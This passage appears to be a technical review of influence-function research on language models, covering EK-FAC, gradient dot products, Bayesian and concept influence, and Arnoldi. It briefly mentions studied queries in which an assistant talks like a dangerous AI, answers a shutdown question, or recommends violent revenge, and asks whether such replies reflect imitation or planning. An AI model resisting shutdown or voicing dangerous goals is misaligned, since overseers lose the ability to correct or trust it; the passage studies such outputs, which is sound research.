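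Even a convincing list of influential passages can have more than one explanation. For queries in which the assistant talked like a dangerous AI, the largest model's most influential training passages were mostly science fiction and articles about AI risk. Grosse and colleagues interpret this as imitation. But the same passages might also rank first if the model had learned to plan from thousands of unrelated texts, because no single one of those texts would score highly. They acknowledge this and call their evidence against planning weak.

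### Sensitivity to word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues followed up by writing possible training sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of Astrobia, and computing their influence without training on them. Sentences that gave the office first had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

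Translation showed a similar effect. Grosse and colleagues report that putting the Mandarin before the English reduced influence on an English-to-Mandarin query by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, though, the score falls only from 0.116 to 0.030, about a factor of four.

The researchers suggest that a transformer processes text it has read in its lower layers and predicts the text that follows in its upper layers, so learning a fact in one word order updates the wrong layers for the other. EK-FAC may exaggerate this effect because it ignores the curvature between layers. The experiment measures predicted influence, and the researchers leave open whether actual training would carry a fact from one word order to the other.

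### EK-FAC and the gradient dot product side by side

Grosse and colleagues published lists of top passages from a second estimator, the gradient dot product, only for the smallest model, using 100,000 passages and two queries. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top passage was a talk about Spartan warriors containing the phrase "as long as possible", which also appears in the reply. The dot product's top passage was a rambling craft tutorial. For a query about how economists measure inflation, EK-FAC's top passage mentioned the Consumer Price Index, while the dot product's was a glossary of terms for damaged cars. For that query, 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 passages contained at least one of the query's key terms, compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50.

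The dot product's lists look worse, but Yu and colleagues' removal experiment showed that shared vocabulary is a poor test of attribution. A list that looks right to a reader can therefore miss the data that most influenced the model.

### Reasoning compared with recall

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., ICLR 2025) used EK-FAC to test whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. It studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required both models to find the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model was also given two-step arithmetic, and the larger one linear equations to solve.

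The researchers fitted EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and ranked 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across pretraining. They divided each score by the information content of the model's answer to make long and short answers comparable.

They then looked for the answer to each query in its top 500 documents. For factual questions, they found it 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. However, documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and all 20 on the larger.

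The absence of answers from the top 500 documents matters only if the sample contained them. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, it found such answers for only three steps, so there may have been few for the models to retrieve.

A second result depends less on human interpretation. Across all 5 million documents, the influence scores for two questions of the same reasoning type were usually correlated, while those for two factual questions mostly were not. Scores were also mostly uncorrelated for questions that had similar wording but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation between reasoning questions did seem to come from the way the models laid out their steps. Overall, the pattern supports the idea that a document teaching a procedure helps with many questions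 of that type.

The finding about code is harder to interpret. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning lists ten times as often as expected by chance, but they were similarly common at the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely.

Ruis and colleagues also consider the possibility that the models rely on documents so rare that a random sample misses them, leaving a list of weaker, more general ones. This would reverse their conclusion, but they think it is unlikely because the top documents were relevant and the correlations were strong.

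They tested causation on fine-tuning data. When they removed the documents EK-FAC ranked highest from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning set and retrained the model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random documents or those chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC at that size, but they had no such check for the claims about reasoning, which concern pretraining.

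### Poor lists from two methods on Pythia

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* is a rare case of a rival estimator run beside EK-FAC on a language model with billions of parameters. Its method creates many slightly altered versions of the trained model and records every example's loss in each. With the sign used here, the score is the covariance

$$I_{\text{Bayes}}(z,q)=\operatorname{Cov}_{\theta}\big[L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big],$$

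which is high when the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together. To a first approximation this equals damped influence.

The researchers tried both methods on Pythia-2.8B, using a query from Grosse and colleagues in which an assistant describes its objectives. Neither method's top three passages had an obvious connection to the query. The Bayesian scores came largely from common tokens such as "my" and the full stop.

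The test had only 400 candidate passages. If one passage in 10,000 is clearly relevant, a sample that small has about a 4 per cent chance of containing any. Both methods would still rank some passages highest if none were relevant, so the poor lists are weak evidence against either method.

More worryingly, repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results, so a reader with the list from one run cannot tell which passages a second run would have kept. The researchers blame the random labels that EK-FAC draws from the model when it estimates the curvature. In their speed comparison, however, they fitted EK-FAC on a million passages, which should average out much of that noise. They also stored the results in a low-precision number format, which may have contributed.

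The Bayesian method is also not a dependable reference for language models. On Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it had an LDS of 0.11 even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC scored 0.22, only slightly above the gradient dot product's 0.20, so its advantage may not be large on every language model.

### Tracing a concept instead of a reply

A query's loss depends on every word of the reply, including words that have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces it with the activity of a concept inside the model. Let $h(q)$ be the activations of one layer on the query and $v$ a direction in them that researchers have linked to a trait such as malice. The score is

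$$I_v(z)=-\nabla\langle v,\,h(q)\rangle^\top(\hat G+\delta I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen the concept. The inverse is still EK-FAC's.

In one example, a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second set seems more relevant, but the paper warns that people reading top examples disagree, miss patterns and find what they expect.

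The researchers therefore fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, then removed the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. Removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence reduced the harmful traits more reliably than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence. On three of the datasets, the two sets of scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, although both used EK-FAC. The choice of what to measure can thus change the ranking a great deal even when the approximate inverse stays the same.

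Some uses may not require the inverse. On a set of real conversations, the best filter was the dot product of $v$ with each example's activations, which was about 20 times faster and used no gradients. Training on the 5 per cent of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on all of them, with a harmfulness score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

### The largest language model analysed with Arnoldi

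No published study appears to have used Arnoldi influence on a language model with billions of parameters. The largest language model it has been used on seems to be the LongT5 question-answering model in *Make Every Example Count*, from 2023. Grosse and colleagues wrote that year that the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was the 300-million-parameter vision Transformer of Schioppa and colleagues. If their account was complete, the LongT5 model had at most 300 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger Command R model.

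Memory is one obstacle to using Arnoldi on the largest models, but 200 Arnoldi vectors for the 810-million-parameter model would take a manageable 650 gigabytes. Researchers could therefore add Arnoldi's list as a third in the comparison of EK-FAC with the dot product.
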